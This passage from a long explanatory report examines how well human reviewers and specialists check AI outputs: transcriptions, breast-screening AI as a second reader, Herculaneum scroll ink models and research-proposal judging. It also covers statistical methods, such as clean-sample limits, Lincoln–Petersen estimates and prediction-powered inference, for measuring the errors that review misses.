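The comparison with physicians is only rough, because Biro's physicians checked messages, and Fox and colleagues did not test people on the notes. The choice of model also matters. Without listing any facts, a judge from Google's Gemini family flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and 2% of the complete ones, though it was still much better at spotting additions and alterations.

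Omissions are an even bigger problem when volunteers review one name at a time. If the software skips a person on a census page, no reviewer will be asked to check that person's name. Someone has to look at the whole page, and the work of Fox and colleagues suggests starting with the image. A volunteer could count the people on the page before opening the draft, then compare that count with the number of people in the draft. This takes little time and would expose most skipped lines, unless the software had also invented or duplicated a person.

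### When reviewers resist the machine

Some studies have found little or no automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested specialists on tasks from their own field, such as breast screening.

Many of the studies that found automation bias used online workers, who judged things like whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave specialists an unfamiliar task. Three tested specialists on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of it. These groups add up to ten studies instead of nine, so the exact counts are doubtful, but the pattern is fairly clear.

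Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that people with no stake in a task do not check the AI's answers properly. A £0.75 bonus did not make Beck and colleagues' workers more accurate, which is slight evidence against this, although the bonus may have been too small. Knowledge could explain the pattern just as well, because a specialist who looks at a familiar kind of image often has an opinion before reading the machine's answer. The studies also differed in too many other ways to separate the two explanations.

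Specialists can miss errors too. The physicians in Biro's study missed most of the errors in a kind of message that many of them answer at work, and radiologists in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* often followed wrong suggestions.

Among archive volunteers, a genealogist checking records from a village they have studied for years is much like a specialist doing their usual task. A newcomer has less knowledge to help them spot a plausible mistake.

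### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Researchers have tested some ways of making review more effective, but others are still proposals or have only indirect evidence.

| Remedy | What researchers have tested | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the image before seeing the draft | Forming a view first can lead to more accurate decisions (studies reviewed by Ziadeh and Knoche) | How much it would improve the review of AI transcriptions |
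| Showing two conflicting drafts | Yi's juries worked from two readings, but Yi had no group with one | Whether people catch more errors than they would from one draft |
| Highlighting doubtful words | Disagreements between models marked 76% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors | Whether reviewers miss more errors elsewhere |
| Planting errors | Written Rummage used planted words to check proofreaders | Whether planted errors make reviewers more careful |
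| Telling reviewers how many errors to expect | Early exposure to errors had no clear effect (Beck and colleagues) | The effect of giving a number |
| Having one group judge and another correct | No direct test; Beck and colleagues propose it | Whether it catches enough extra errors to justify the labour |
| Paying for accuracy | A small bonus had no clear effect (Beck and colleagues) | Larger rewards |

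A blind first reading is the best-supported method, though most of the evidence comes from medical decisions. The gain may be modest for transcription, since independent keying and arbitration left only slightly fewer errors than review in the FamilySearch experiment. It also requires a full keying. The program should save the volunteer's reading before showing the draft. Otherwise a volunteer who typed "Broyle" might see "Boyle", lose confidence and change the entry, and the archive would have no record that the two readings had differed.

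Showing the reviewer two drafts takes less work. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that alternative ideas might reduce the influence of a single suggestion, but they did not test this. If one model outputs "Boyle" and the other "Broyle", the reviewer can't simply approve the screen and has a reason to look for the "r". But the reviewer may also assume that one of the two drafts must be right, which was not true for Douvillé in Yi's test.

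Highlighting saves the most time because reviewers can skip everything else, but this is also its main danger. Ziadeh and Knoche warn that tired people may look only at what the AI has highlighted. Those reviewers would then miss every error that the models share, such as the 33 in Humphries's test. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest showing the model's confidence, but showing high confidence in "Boyle" would only make the reviewer more likely to accept it. An archive that uses highlights could find out how many errors they miss by sending a few unmarked words to someone who has not seen the draft.

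Planted errors can measure how well people review, whether or not they improve the reviewing. Beck and colleagues propose scattering test items throughout a task, which would show whether attention fades. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and also correct 30 real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to spot, the draft had about 50 real errors and about 20 remain.

That estimate can be badly wrong if the planted errors are too easy to spot. Suppose a draft has 100 real errors of the kind that Beck and colleagues' workers caught 31% of the time, and an archive plants errors of the kind they caught 82% of the time. The reviewers would correct 31 real errors, and the archive would estimate that about seven remained when there were still 69. The archive should therefore plant misreadings like "Boyle" for "Broyle", preferably copied from the software's real errors, and remove any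 that the reviewers miss.

Simple attention checks can miss the influence of a machine's suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues mixed easy test questions into their task, and the failure rate on these did not change significantly when workers saw GPT-4's suggestions. The workers were evidently still paying attention, but their other answers moved much closer to GPT-4's.

Telling reviewers how many errors to expect might keep them looking after a long run of correct names. The archive would first need a reliable error rate from a truth set. A general rate, such as one wrong name in forty, would be safer than an exact number for each batch, because someone told to find five errors might stop at the fifth or, having found only three, "correct" two good names. Three wrong figures in a row did not make Beck and colleagues' workers noticeably more careful, so an archive should try such a warning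 on a few batches with planted errors before relying on it.

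## How well do specialists judge outputs that few others can check?

Anyone who can read old handwriting can check a line of a census, but few people can tell whether a pale patch on an X-ray is a tumour or whether a mark inside a burnt scroll is a Greek letter. When a specialist judges an AI's answer to such a question, a second specialist may share any mistake the first one made, so testing the judgement requires another kind of evidence. In breast screening, that evidence appears within a few years, because missed cancers grow. A better scan provided it for one of the scrolls, but there is almost no such evidence for research proposals.

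### Breast screening with an AI as second reader

The NHS, Britain's public health service, invites women aged 50 to 70 for a breast X-ray (mammogram) every three years. Two trained readers, usually radiologists, each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, other readers arbitrate. This is close to double keying, although the second reader can often look at the first one's opinion. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) reports that double reading with arbitration finds 6–15% more cancers than single reading, but it takes two specialists' time for every woman.

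Sharma and colleagues simulated using an AI as the second reader on 275,900 past screening cases from Britain and Hungary. When the two original readers had agreed and only the AI differed, there was no arbitrator's ruling to use, so they reused the original second reader's decision. The AI was therefore always overruled in these cases, and any cancer that only the AI had flagged counted as missed.

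Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used real arbitrators instead. They took past mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres and left out about 4,400 women, nearly all because the AI, made by Google, could not process their images. The human arm kept the two original readers' decisions, while the AI arm replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's. Twenty-two readers worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases from the two arms. Because the images were old, the rulings affected nobody's care.

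The standard of truth was whether a woman was diagnosed with cancer within 39 months of her mammogram, and 723 women were. The original screening had caught 352 of these cancers. Another 136 were found between screenings, usually because of symptoms, and 235 at the next screening three years later. These 371 later cancers are the most interesting because they show whether the AI could find something the clinics had not.

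The counts below follow from the study's percentages. Before arbitration, a woman counts as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her.

| | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught at the original screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Cancers found between screenings (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
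| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Women without cancer recalled (of 44,879) | About 3,900 | About 1,600 | About 5,300 | About 1,400 |

The AI and one human together flagged 124 of the 371 later cancers, while two humans flagged 51. After arbitration, 31 were still flagged in the AI arm and 21 in the human arm, so the AI arm's lead fell from 73 cancers to 10. Counting all cancers, the AI arm finished with 356 and the human arm with 347, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

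Arbitration did serve its main purpose of preventing unnecessary recalls. In the AI arm, it spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall but missed 117 cancers, or about 33 false alarms avoided per missed cancer. People will disagree about whether that is a good trade, since a recall is frightening but usually ends with good news, while a delayed diagnosis can be fatal.

The human arm also gives a rough idea of how much arbitrators differ. The study's pairs dismissed 26 cancers that the clinics had caught from the same images. In some cases the pairs had less information than the original panels, because the surviving paperwork did not always record where the first readers had seen something suspicious. Even so, one specialist panel evidently will not always repeat another's ruling.

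### Why the arbitrators overruled the AI

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women whom it had correctly flagged for recall. Of these, 13 had cancers found at the original screening, 28 between screenings and 52 at the next screening. The arbitrators could see the boxes that the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, but not the AI's confidence in each box or why it had drawn it.

For 84 of the 93 women, other experts had marked where the cancer was, so Warren and colleagues could check the AI's boxes.

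| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other area | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only areas without the cancer | 36 |

In the last group, the AI flagged women who did have cancer but marked the wrong spot, much as a volunteer might type the right surname from the wrong line. An arbitrator who examined the marked box and found healthy tissue had judged it correctly. Part of the AI's apparent lead over the human readers was therefore luck, but a study that only counted recalls would have credited the AI with finding these cancers.

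The other 48 cases are more worrying because the AI had marked a real cancer and the arbitrators dismissed the mark. Some of these cancers may have been too faint for anyone to recognise at the time. If a model can detect a pattern that people cannot see, an arbitrator who trusts only their own eyes will overrule it exactly when it adds something. In an archive, a model might read "Broyle" from a trace of ink visible only at high contrast. An arbitrator looking at the ordinary image would change it to "Boyle", and the index would be no better than if the model had missed the "r" too.

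The arbitrators had reasons to be sceptical of the AI. About 93% of the cases they saw in the two arms were women without cancer, and they correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. They could also compare new mammograms with earlier ones, which the AI did not use. Three-quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram, compared with half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. A patch that has not changed in three years is usually less alarming than a new one. Wrong boxes may also have distracted the arbitrators. The AI drew an average of 1.27 wrong boxes on the cancer cases where arbitrators overruled it, compared with 0.52 on all women with cancer.

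Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence level for each box, naming the kind of abnormality the AI has found, and telling readers afterwards which of its flags turned out to be cancer. They also mention sending the AI's most confident cases directly to recall, or offering some women extra imaging or an earlier appointment. Extra imaging seems especially promising because it gives the arbitrator new evidence rather than another opinion on the same image.

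Replacing the second reader with AI also moved some of the work to the arbitrators. The number of arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283, and more than doubled at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. Warren and colleagues calculated that the AI still saved 40% of reading time if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. The saving falls to about a third if the total for the human arm includes the time it already spent on arbitration. Either saving matters in a country that is 30% short of radiologists. But a centre where only the most senior readers arbitrate could save time overall and still end up with a queue for arbitration, as FamilySearch did.

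### When the second reader knows what the first one thought

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied a form of sequential review, with the AI first and a person second. Five radiologists and a commercial AI marked suspicious areas on the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four other radiologists then reviewed all 220 sets of mammograms with a first reader's marks on the screen, and could accept the marks, dismiss them or add their own. For each woman, a computer randomly selected whether the marks came from the AI or a radiologist, and whether the second reader would know which.

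The AI found about as many of the cancers as the radiologists did (84%), but it cleared only 71.5% of healthy breasts, while they cleared 84.5%. The second readers removed only some of the extra false alarms. Their final decisions were right 80.8% of the time when the AI had read first and 85.0% when a radiologist had.

The second readers were nevertheless better at correcting the AI than at correcting their colleagues. After adjusting for whether the first reading was right, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had done the first reading. Second readers also corrected mistakes more often when they knew who had made the marks, in 19.1% of readings compared with 13.6% when they did not know.

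This is the opposite of automation bias, but it also led to errors. On 13 occasions a second reader dismissed a mark on a real cancer, and all 13 marks were the AI's. Distrust of machines cannot fully explain this, because in six of the 13 cases the reader did not know where the mark came from. Most of these cancers were small masses or faint asymmetries. The AI's boxes may have been too large or too small to draw the eye to them, or its false alarms elsewhere may have made the reader doubt the whole set of marks.

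The second readers' corrections also depended on the type of finding. They dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms about large calcium deposits, which are usually easy to recognise as harmless, but only 21% of those about benign masses. Specialists are good at checking a machine's output when they could have judged the case confidently on their own.

The exact rates probably would not hold in a real clinic. Nearly four in ten of these women had cancer, compared with around one in a hundred at an ordinary screening, and readers who keep finding cancers may stay more alert. The second readers also had no earlier mammograms to compare against. The comparison between AI and human first readers is more reliable, because these limitations applied to both groups of cases.

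### Reading scrolls that nobody can open

Papyrologists, who study ancient papyri, face a similar problem, but they have no later diagnosis to check their judgments against. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of scrolls at Herculaneum into lumps of charcoal that break apart when unrolled, so researchers take a detailed 3D X-ray of a scroll and use a computer to trace the rolled-up sheet and flatten it. The ink is mostly carbon, like the burnt papyrus, so an AI model has to mark where the ink probably is before a papyrologist can try to read the Greek.

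The first word read from an unopened Herculaneum scroll came in 2023, from a public contest called the Vesuvius Challenge. Luke Farritor, a 21-year-old student, trained a model on a faint cracked texture that another contestant had noticed on the papyrus. The organisers sent Farritor's image to a panel of papyrologists, who worked separately and all identified 13 letters (Vesuvius Challenge, *First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll by 21yo computer science student*, 2023). The papyrologists also rated their confidence in each letter as over 80%, 50–80% or under 50%. The letters included *porphyras*, a rare word for purple. One papyrologist warned that the final letter might belong to the next word.

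The readings may have been less independent than they appear. Papyrologists on the organisers' team had already seen an earlier version of the image and immediately read *porphyras* in it, so some of the panel may have known what to expect. A second contestant, Youssef Nader, found the same word with a different model and a clearer image, but had seen Farritor's result and chosen to search the same patch. Nader then labelled shapes that looked like letters and trained the model on those labels, so expecting the word could have influenced the image. Nader's result still supports Farritor's, but less strongly than an independent discovery would have.

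The organisers were stricter when they judged the contest's $700,000 main prize, which required four passages of 140 characters with at least 85% of the characters readable. Vesuvius Challenge (2024) reports that papyrologists received anonymous entries and that each, working alone, recovered the most text from the same entry. They assessed every letter shape, according to the University of Kentucky, where much of the technology began. A technical team also reran the winners' code and got similar images. The winning entry, by Nader, Farritor and Julian Schilliger, revealed more than 2,000 characters.

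Independent readings like these are good evidence that the letters are in the image and not imagined by one scholar, but they cannot show that the image matches the scroll. If the model had drawn a convincing but false letter, all the papyrologists would have agreed on it and been wrong about the scroll.

The contest had two defences against this. First, the models classified one tiny patch of papyrus at a time as ink or no ink, without any knowledge of Greek. They couldn't replace an odd spelling with a usual one, as the language models did when they turned "Mooss" into "Moose", so their mistakes should look like broken strokes or blots rather than plausible words. Second, different teams' models produced very similar images of the same area.

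But those teams all started from the same flattened sheets, which the organisers' staff had traced. If the staff had followed the wrong layer of papyrus, every model would have found real ink in the wrong place, and every papyrologist would have read the same false text. Schilliger's program provided a partial check when it automatically retraced some of the known areas and found the same writing.

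### A whole scroll and a second scan

By 2026 the project had read everything that survives of one scroll. Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*, recovered the lower parts of 22 columns from what appears to be a Stoic work on ethics. Nine papyrologists transcribed the text and checked each other's work. They accepted a reading only if it met three conditions:

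1. The traced surface followed the papyrus layer closely in the X-ray.
2. The letters kept their shape when the team repeated the flattening or ran the model again.
3. Papyrologists endorsed the reading independently or settled it by consensus.

The first two conditions test the image and the third tests the reading. However, repeated runs mostly catch random faults, because a model with a consistent bias will draw the same wrong stroke each time. Consensus is also weaker evidence than independent endorsement, because one colleague can persuade the other eight.

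Tracing remains the riskiest step. In a tightly packed scroll, the computer can slip from one layer to the next, so that a line begins in one column and ends in another. Every letter would still be genuine, just as every physician's name in the medical directory was genuine when the software missed a town heading. A papyrologist may notice that the Greek stops making sense, but could easily blame the damage in a text full of holes. People therefore checked the tracing against the X-ray, which took about 25 hours for each of the scroll's 31 turns, or nearly 800 hours in all.

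The transcription also shows readers where the papyrologists were unsure. A dot under a letter marks it as uncertain, and square brackets enclose letters they supplied where the papyrus is missing. About 33 of the 860 square centimetres of writing have traces of ink that nobody could read securely. In one line, the translation has "fear", with a note that the word might be "god", which differs by one letter in Greek. An archive that publishes only the winning version of a disputed surname leaves out this kind of information.

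The strongest check on the 2023 text came from a new scan of the same scroll. The original contest used X-ray images with points about 7.9 thousandths of a millimetre apart. In the new scan they are 2.4 thousandths apart, which is fine enough for people to see the ink directly, and it lies where the earlier models had predicted. Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026) calls this an independent confirmation. It is better evidence than another papyrologist's reading of the old image, because the new scan could have shown that the ink was somewhere else. But it does not settle which letter an incomplete stroke belongs to, or what an ambiguous word means.

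The scroll that the team read in full has had no such check. Its ink is much harder to see in the X-ray, and the team improved the model over five rounds by training it on predictions of its own that an expert had selected. They judged the improvement on a column left out of the training, where more text appeared each time. Nobody knows the correct text of that column, so papyrologists could judge the extra writing only by its appearance.

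### Research proposals and the limits of expert agreement

A research proposal has no correct text to check it against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell good proposals from bad ones in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. It used the judgement of experienced researchers as the standard.

Baig and colleagues had a model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. They scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The second pair had not heard the first pair's discussion, so the two pairs' scores could be compared to measure agreement.

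| Which preferences Baig and colleagues compared | How often researchers in the other pair agreed |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident, before discussion | 59% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |

Tossing a coin would give 50%, so before filtering, these experts agreed hardly more often than chance about which proposal was better. Discussion did not help on its own. It seems to have helped only the researchers who were strongly confident, and that result rests on just 65 comparisons. Some disagreements turned out to be simple misreadings of a proposal, which discussion can correct, but it can't settle disagreements about whether a technique would work.

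For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other and was strongly confident after discussion. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would make the same choice 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they compared one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where someone else had scored both, agreement was 83%.

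The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice on 60% of the pairs, and the lowest score was 41%. Even 60% is weak evidence of skill. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all 19 had guessed, the highest score would probably have been close to 60%. In favour of Fable 5, its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

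That last figure implies that Fable 5 did very badly on the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged by that anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on these pairs. The order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points.

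Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance here, although Baig and colleagues count them among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Being good at carrying out tasks evidently does not guarantee that a model's taste in research will match experts'.

Even a perfect judge is unlikely to score 100%. Suppose one proposal in each pair is truly better, all experts are equally good at spotting it, and their errors are independent. If two experts agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² is roughly 0.77. A model that always chose the better proposal would then match the experts' labels on only about 87% of pairs. On the unfiltered proposals, where experts agreed 53% of the time, each expert would be right only about 62% of the time.

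The experts' errors are probably not independent, though, because all ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre and may share opinions about which methods are promising. If they all favour an idea that is wrong, a model that rejects it will lose marks. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead labels 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to a conference, with the scores that peer reviewers gave those papers for soundness. A completed paper gives reviewers more evidence than a proposal would, but their scores are still opinions. To check judgements against outcomes, as the later cancers allowed, someone would have to carry out both proposals in a pair and compare the results, which could take months for each one.

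### Proofs that a computer can check

Long mathematical proofs can also have very few qualified judges, but a computer can do most of the judging. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and every step of its proof. A small program at its core checks that each step follows from the rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. A confident tone or a familiar method does not affect the result, so the program has no equivalent of automation bias.

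Once a proof has passed this check, an expert can judge whether the theorem is true without following the whole argument. The expert only needs to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended and that the proof adds no extra assumptions. Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses.

Reading the statement still takes care. In Lean, subtraction on the counting numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing a number by zero also gives 0. Someone who forgets these conventions can write a formula that looks right but means something else. A statement can also be true only because its conditions contradict each other. Lean will accept a proof that "every whole number that is both even and odd is divisible by 1,000", because no such number exists.

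The remaining task suits double keying unusually well. Two experts can independently translate the same conjecture into Lean, and then they or an AI can try to prove that the two versions are equivalent. If they succeed, the versions match in meaning, even if the code is almost entirely different. A failed attempt shows the experts where to look for a discrepancy. Both experts could still choose the same wrong definition, but other mathematicians can read the definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

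### Comparing two outputs that differ in every line

If two volunteers type different surnames for David Broyle, at least one has miscopied the page. But two different research proposals can both be excellent, and two good translators may word the same sentence entirely differently, so a difference between outputs like these is not evidence of an error. Software that flags every difference will send all such outputs to the arbitrator, which saves the project no work.

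A project can instead compare a few things on which two good answers ought to agree.

| Output | What to compare | What a match can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| A mammogram reading | The decision and the area marked | A cancer that neither reader can see |
| A scroll transcription | Each letter, with the reader's confidence in it | A fault in the flattened image |
| A translation | Names, dates, negatives and who did what to whom | A word that both translators misunderstood; the tone |
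| A computer program | The results from the same inputs | Faults on inputs that nobody tried |
| A formal theorem | Whether each version implies the other | The same wrong definition in both |
| A judgement of a research proposal | The score and the main reason for it | Opinions that all the experts share |

The reasons and locations matter because matching decisions are often weak evidence. Suppose two readers each recall 5% of women at random, without looking at the mammograms. They will agree on about 90% of women, nearly always because neither reader recalled them. If the readers must also mark the suspicious area, two random recalls will seldom match. Similarly, two experts who prefer the same proposal for opposite reasons give the project less support than their votes suggest.

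Someone also has to extract these points from the longer outputs, and can leave out the one that matters. It is safer to choose them from the source or the task before anyone sees either output, as the AI judges did when they listed the facts in a medical transcript before looking for them in the note. A translation checker might write down from the source that the witness did *not* see the accused, then look for that fact in both translations. If the checker started from the first translation and it had dropped the "not", they might never think to check whether the witness saw the accused.

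When the answer depends on judgement, each expert should record their scores and reasons before they talk. They can then correct misreadings through discussion without losing the record of their initial disagreement. If they still disagree after rereading the proposals, a third opinion may settle which one gets funded, but it is weak evidence of which research would have worked.

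## How should scarce expert checks be spent?

An arbitrator's rulings provide no information about the items on which two readers agree. In the earlier example of 10,000 fields, the same 662 disagreements could have occurred with 12 hidden errors or with 169.

The archive could find out which by having an expert check 300 of the agreed fields, chosen at random. If 169 of the 9,338 agreed fields are wrong, the expert should find about five errors, and will find none less than 1% of the time. If only 12 are wrong, the expert will probably find none. Nearly all of these checks will confirm a correct field, so they will fix few errors, but they are the only checks that measure how many errors the comparison missed. The fields have to be chosen at random because an error rate measured on suspicious-looking fields would not apply to the rest.

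### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an expert checks n randomly chosen fields and finds no errors. If a share p of all the agreed fields is wrong, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Medical researchers use the same formula when no patient in a small trial has had a given side effect, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains.

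| Random checks, all clean | The error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 750 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Yi's spot check of 60 agreed fields found no errors, which puts it in the top row and shows only that the error rate was probably below 4.9%. Yi had argued from independence that the rate would be under 0.4%, but supporting that would take about 750 clean checks. Even if one agreed field in 100 had been wrong, a check of 60 would have found no errors more than half the time.

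The formula also holds only if the checker notices every error. If the checker notices only two-thirds of them, the limit for 60 clean checks rises from 4.9% to about 7.3%. The checker should therefore key the field before seeing the agreed reading.

In Humphries's test, the agreed text held 33 errors in 9,686 words, or about one in 290. An expert who checked 60 random words of that text would find no errors about four times out of five. An expert who checked 3,000 words would find about ten errors and could estimate the error rate at between 0.16% and 0.6%.

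An archive that hopes to show an error rate below 0.1% will probably need more than 3,000 checks. Even if the true rate is 0.05%, the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 checks is only 22%, and a single error raises the number needed to about 4,700. Precise estimates take far more checks. *How many to sample?*, a set of guidelines for monitoring animal welfare, calculates that when the true rate of a problem is 1%, it takes about 29,800 checks to get an expected upper limit of 1.1%.

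The size of the collection hardly matters, so a random 3,000 names from FamilySearch's 10 billion would be about as informative as 3,000 from a single state. Checking them at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours. But the overall error rate can hide a higher rate in one language, so each language that matters to the archive needs its own sample. If only 30 of the 3,000 names came from Khmer registers and all 30 were right, the error rate for Khmer could still be nearly 10%.

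The checks should also be spread across many pages. Three thousand fields could come from just 15 census pages, and one misread heading might affect dozens of those fields. The archive should choose places on the images rather than rows in the index, because an expert who starts from the index will never find a person whom every reader left out.

### Estimating the errors that two checkers missed

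Another approach has two checkers search the same transcription separately. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 of these errors were found by both. The second checker found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If the second checker also found 60% of all the errors, the transcription contains about 50, because 30 is 60% of 50. Together the checkers found 46 different errors (40 + 30 − 24), so about four remain unfound.

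In general, if the checkers find a and b errors and have c in common:

total errors ≈ a × b / c

Ecologists call this the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many in a second catch are marked. The mathematician George Pólya applied the idea to proofreading in the 1970s. Readers of his article pointed out that Edward Deming and Chandra Sekar had published the same formula in 1949, and that demographers used it to estimate births and deaths (Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* reprints the correspondence).

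The estimate is reliable only when there are many errors. If the two checkers find no errors in common, the formula divides by zero. With 50 errors and checkers as good as these, the estimate's standard error is nearly three, so between zero and about ten errors could remain unseen. Klazar (2025) proves in *Cardinalities in proofreading* that the formula is usually close when there are enough errors, but the guarantee is very conservative. For these two checkers, it takes about 12,000 errors to guarantee an estimate within 20% of the truth in 95% of cases.

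The more serious problem is that the formula assumes independent checkers and equally visible errors. Suppose a transcription has 100 errors. Each checker has a 90% chance of spotting any of the 50 easy ones, such as "Nekvub", but only a 30% chance of spotting any of the 50 hard ones, such as "Boyle". On average, each checker finds 60 errors, and 45 of these are found by both. The formula then estimates 80 errors in total. The checkers have found 75 between them, so they would conclude that five remain, when 25 do. If neither checker could see the hard errors, the estimate would leave them out.

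Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, shows that assuming all errors are equally visible underestimates how many survive, and that the underestimate grows with each extra reading. If a reader finds 90% of errors on average and all errors are equally visible, one in 10,000 should survive four readings. When Tierney let some errors be harder to see than others, about twice as many survived two readings as would if all were equally visible, and 22 times as many survived four. (The table gives the spread in visibility as 0.05, but the results correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.10.) Early readings remove the easy errors, so those left for later readings are mostly ones that readers tend to miss.

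Checkers' results can also depend on each other because they share a source. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes this problem in studies that estimate the number of cases from two registers. The hospital doctors who code an infection are often the people who report it to the other register, so a case missing from one is more likely to be missing from both, and the estimate comes out too low. The review recommends using at least three sources, so that researchers can test whether two of them depend on each other. A third checker would help an archive in the same way, but would not reveal errors that all three cannot see.

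The formula can also overestimate the total. If one checker concentrates on names and the other on dates, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they find nearly every error. Still, when two people with similar training check the same page, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Correcting a statistic without correcting the records

Some archive users never look up an individual. A historian might want to know only what share of the people in a census were born abroad. Software could read the birthplaces, but if it mistakes foreign places for American ones more often than the reverse, its estimate of the share will be too low no matter how many records it reads.

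A small expert-checked sample can correct the figure. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average:

corrected average = (1/N) × Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) × Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

The first term is the average of the machine's answers, f(X̃ᵢ), over N unchecked records. The second is the machine's average error in n checked records, where Yᵢ is the expert's answer. For a yes/no question, yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The 95% confidence interval is the corrected average plus or minus:

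1.96 × √(variance of the machine's errors / n + variance of the machine's answers / N)

Suppose the software classifies 20% of a million people in a census as born abroad. An expert checks 1,000 other records from the same census, chosen at random, and finds 240 people born abroad. The software identified only 205 of them and wrongly included five other people, for a total of 210. Its figure for the sample is therefore 21% instead of 24%, which is three percentage points too low, so the corrected share for the census is 23%.

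| Method | Share born abroad | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 20.0% | 19.9–20.1% |
| Expert's 1,000 records alone | 24.0% | 21.4–26.6% |
| Both | 23.0% | 21.8–24.2% |

The software's interval is very narrow but centred on the wrong number. Combining the software's output with the expert's checks gives an interval less than half as wide as the expert's checks alone. Without the software, the expert would have had to check about 4,700 records to get an interval that narrow.

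Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that survey statisticians had long used the same calculation, which they called the difference estimator. But AI models can now supply a fairly good answer for every record.

The number of expert checks saved depends on how well the machine's answers track the expert's. By the rule of thumb for averages in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of checks needed falls by about R², the share of the variation in the true answers that the machine's answers explain. In the census example R² is 0.79, so the project needs about 79% fewer checks. The paper's formulas become less reliable with fewer than 20 checked records.

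A poor model can make the result less precise than the expert's sample alone, according to *PPI++* (2023). To prevent this, *PPI++* multiplies the machine's answers by a weight, λ, in both parts of the formula. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the machine's answers. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the machine's answers are biased, and that a suitable weight keeps those answers from reducing precision.

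Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, set out three assumptions:

1. The checked and unchecked records come from the same population, so the machine's errors in the sample are typical of its errors elsewhere.
2. Nobody trained the model on the records in the sample.
3. Every record includes the information that the model needs to give an answer.

An archive's existing arbitration rulings cannot satisfy the first assumption. In Humphries's test, 28% of the flagged words were wrong, compared with 0.3% of the others, so the machine's error rate on flagged words is not typical. The sample also stops being random if the expert skips faint or damaged records. Song and colleagues show that if an answer's value affects whether it is missing, even the expert's figures alone are biased.

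The second assumption is easy to break by accident. If the archive adjusts its instructions to the model until the model does well on the 1,000 checked records, the model will make fewer errors on those records than on the others. The correction will then be too small and the interval too narrow. The archive should use one set of records to improve the model and another to measure it.

Even when all the assumptions hold, this method lets the expert correct only the records that are checked. In the census example, the software was wrong about 40 of the 1,000 people checked. Correcting those leaves about 40,000 wrong birthplaces in the other million records. The historian has a good estimate of the foreign-born population, but someone searching for a Canadian grandfather may still find him listed under Ohio. Surnames can't be averaged, so the formula could be used to estimate how many are wrong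 but not to discover that David Boyle is really David Broyle.

### Do targeted checks find more errors?

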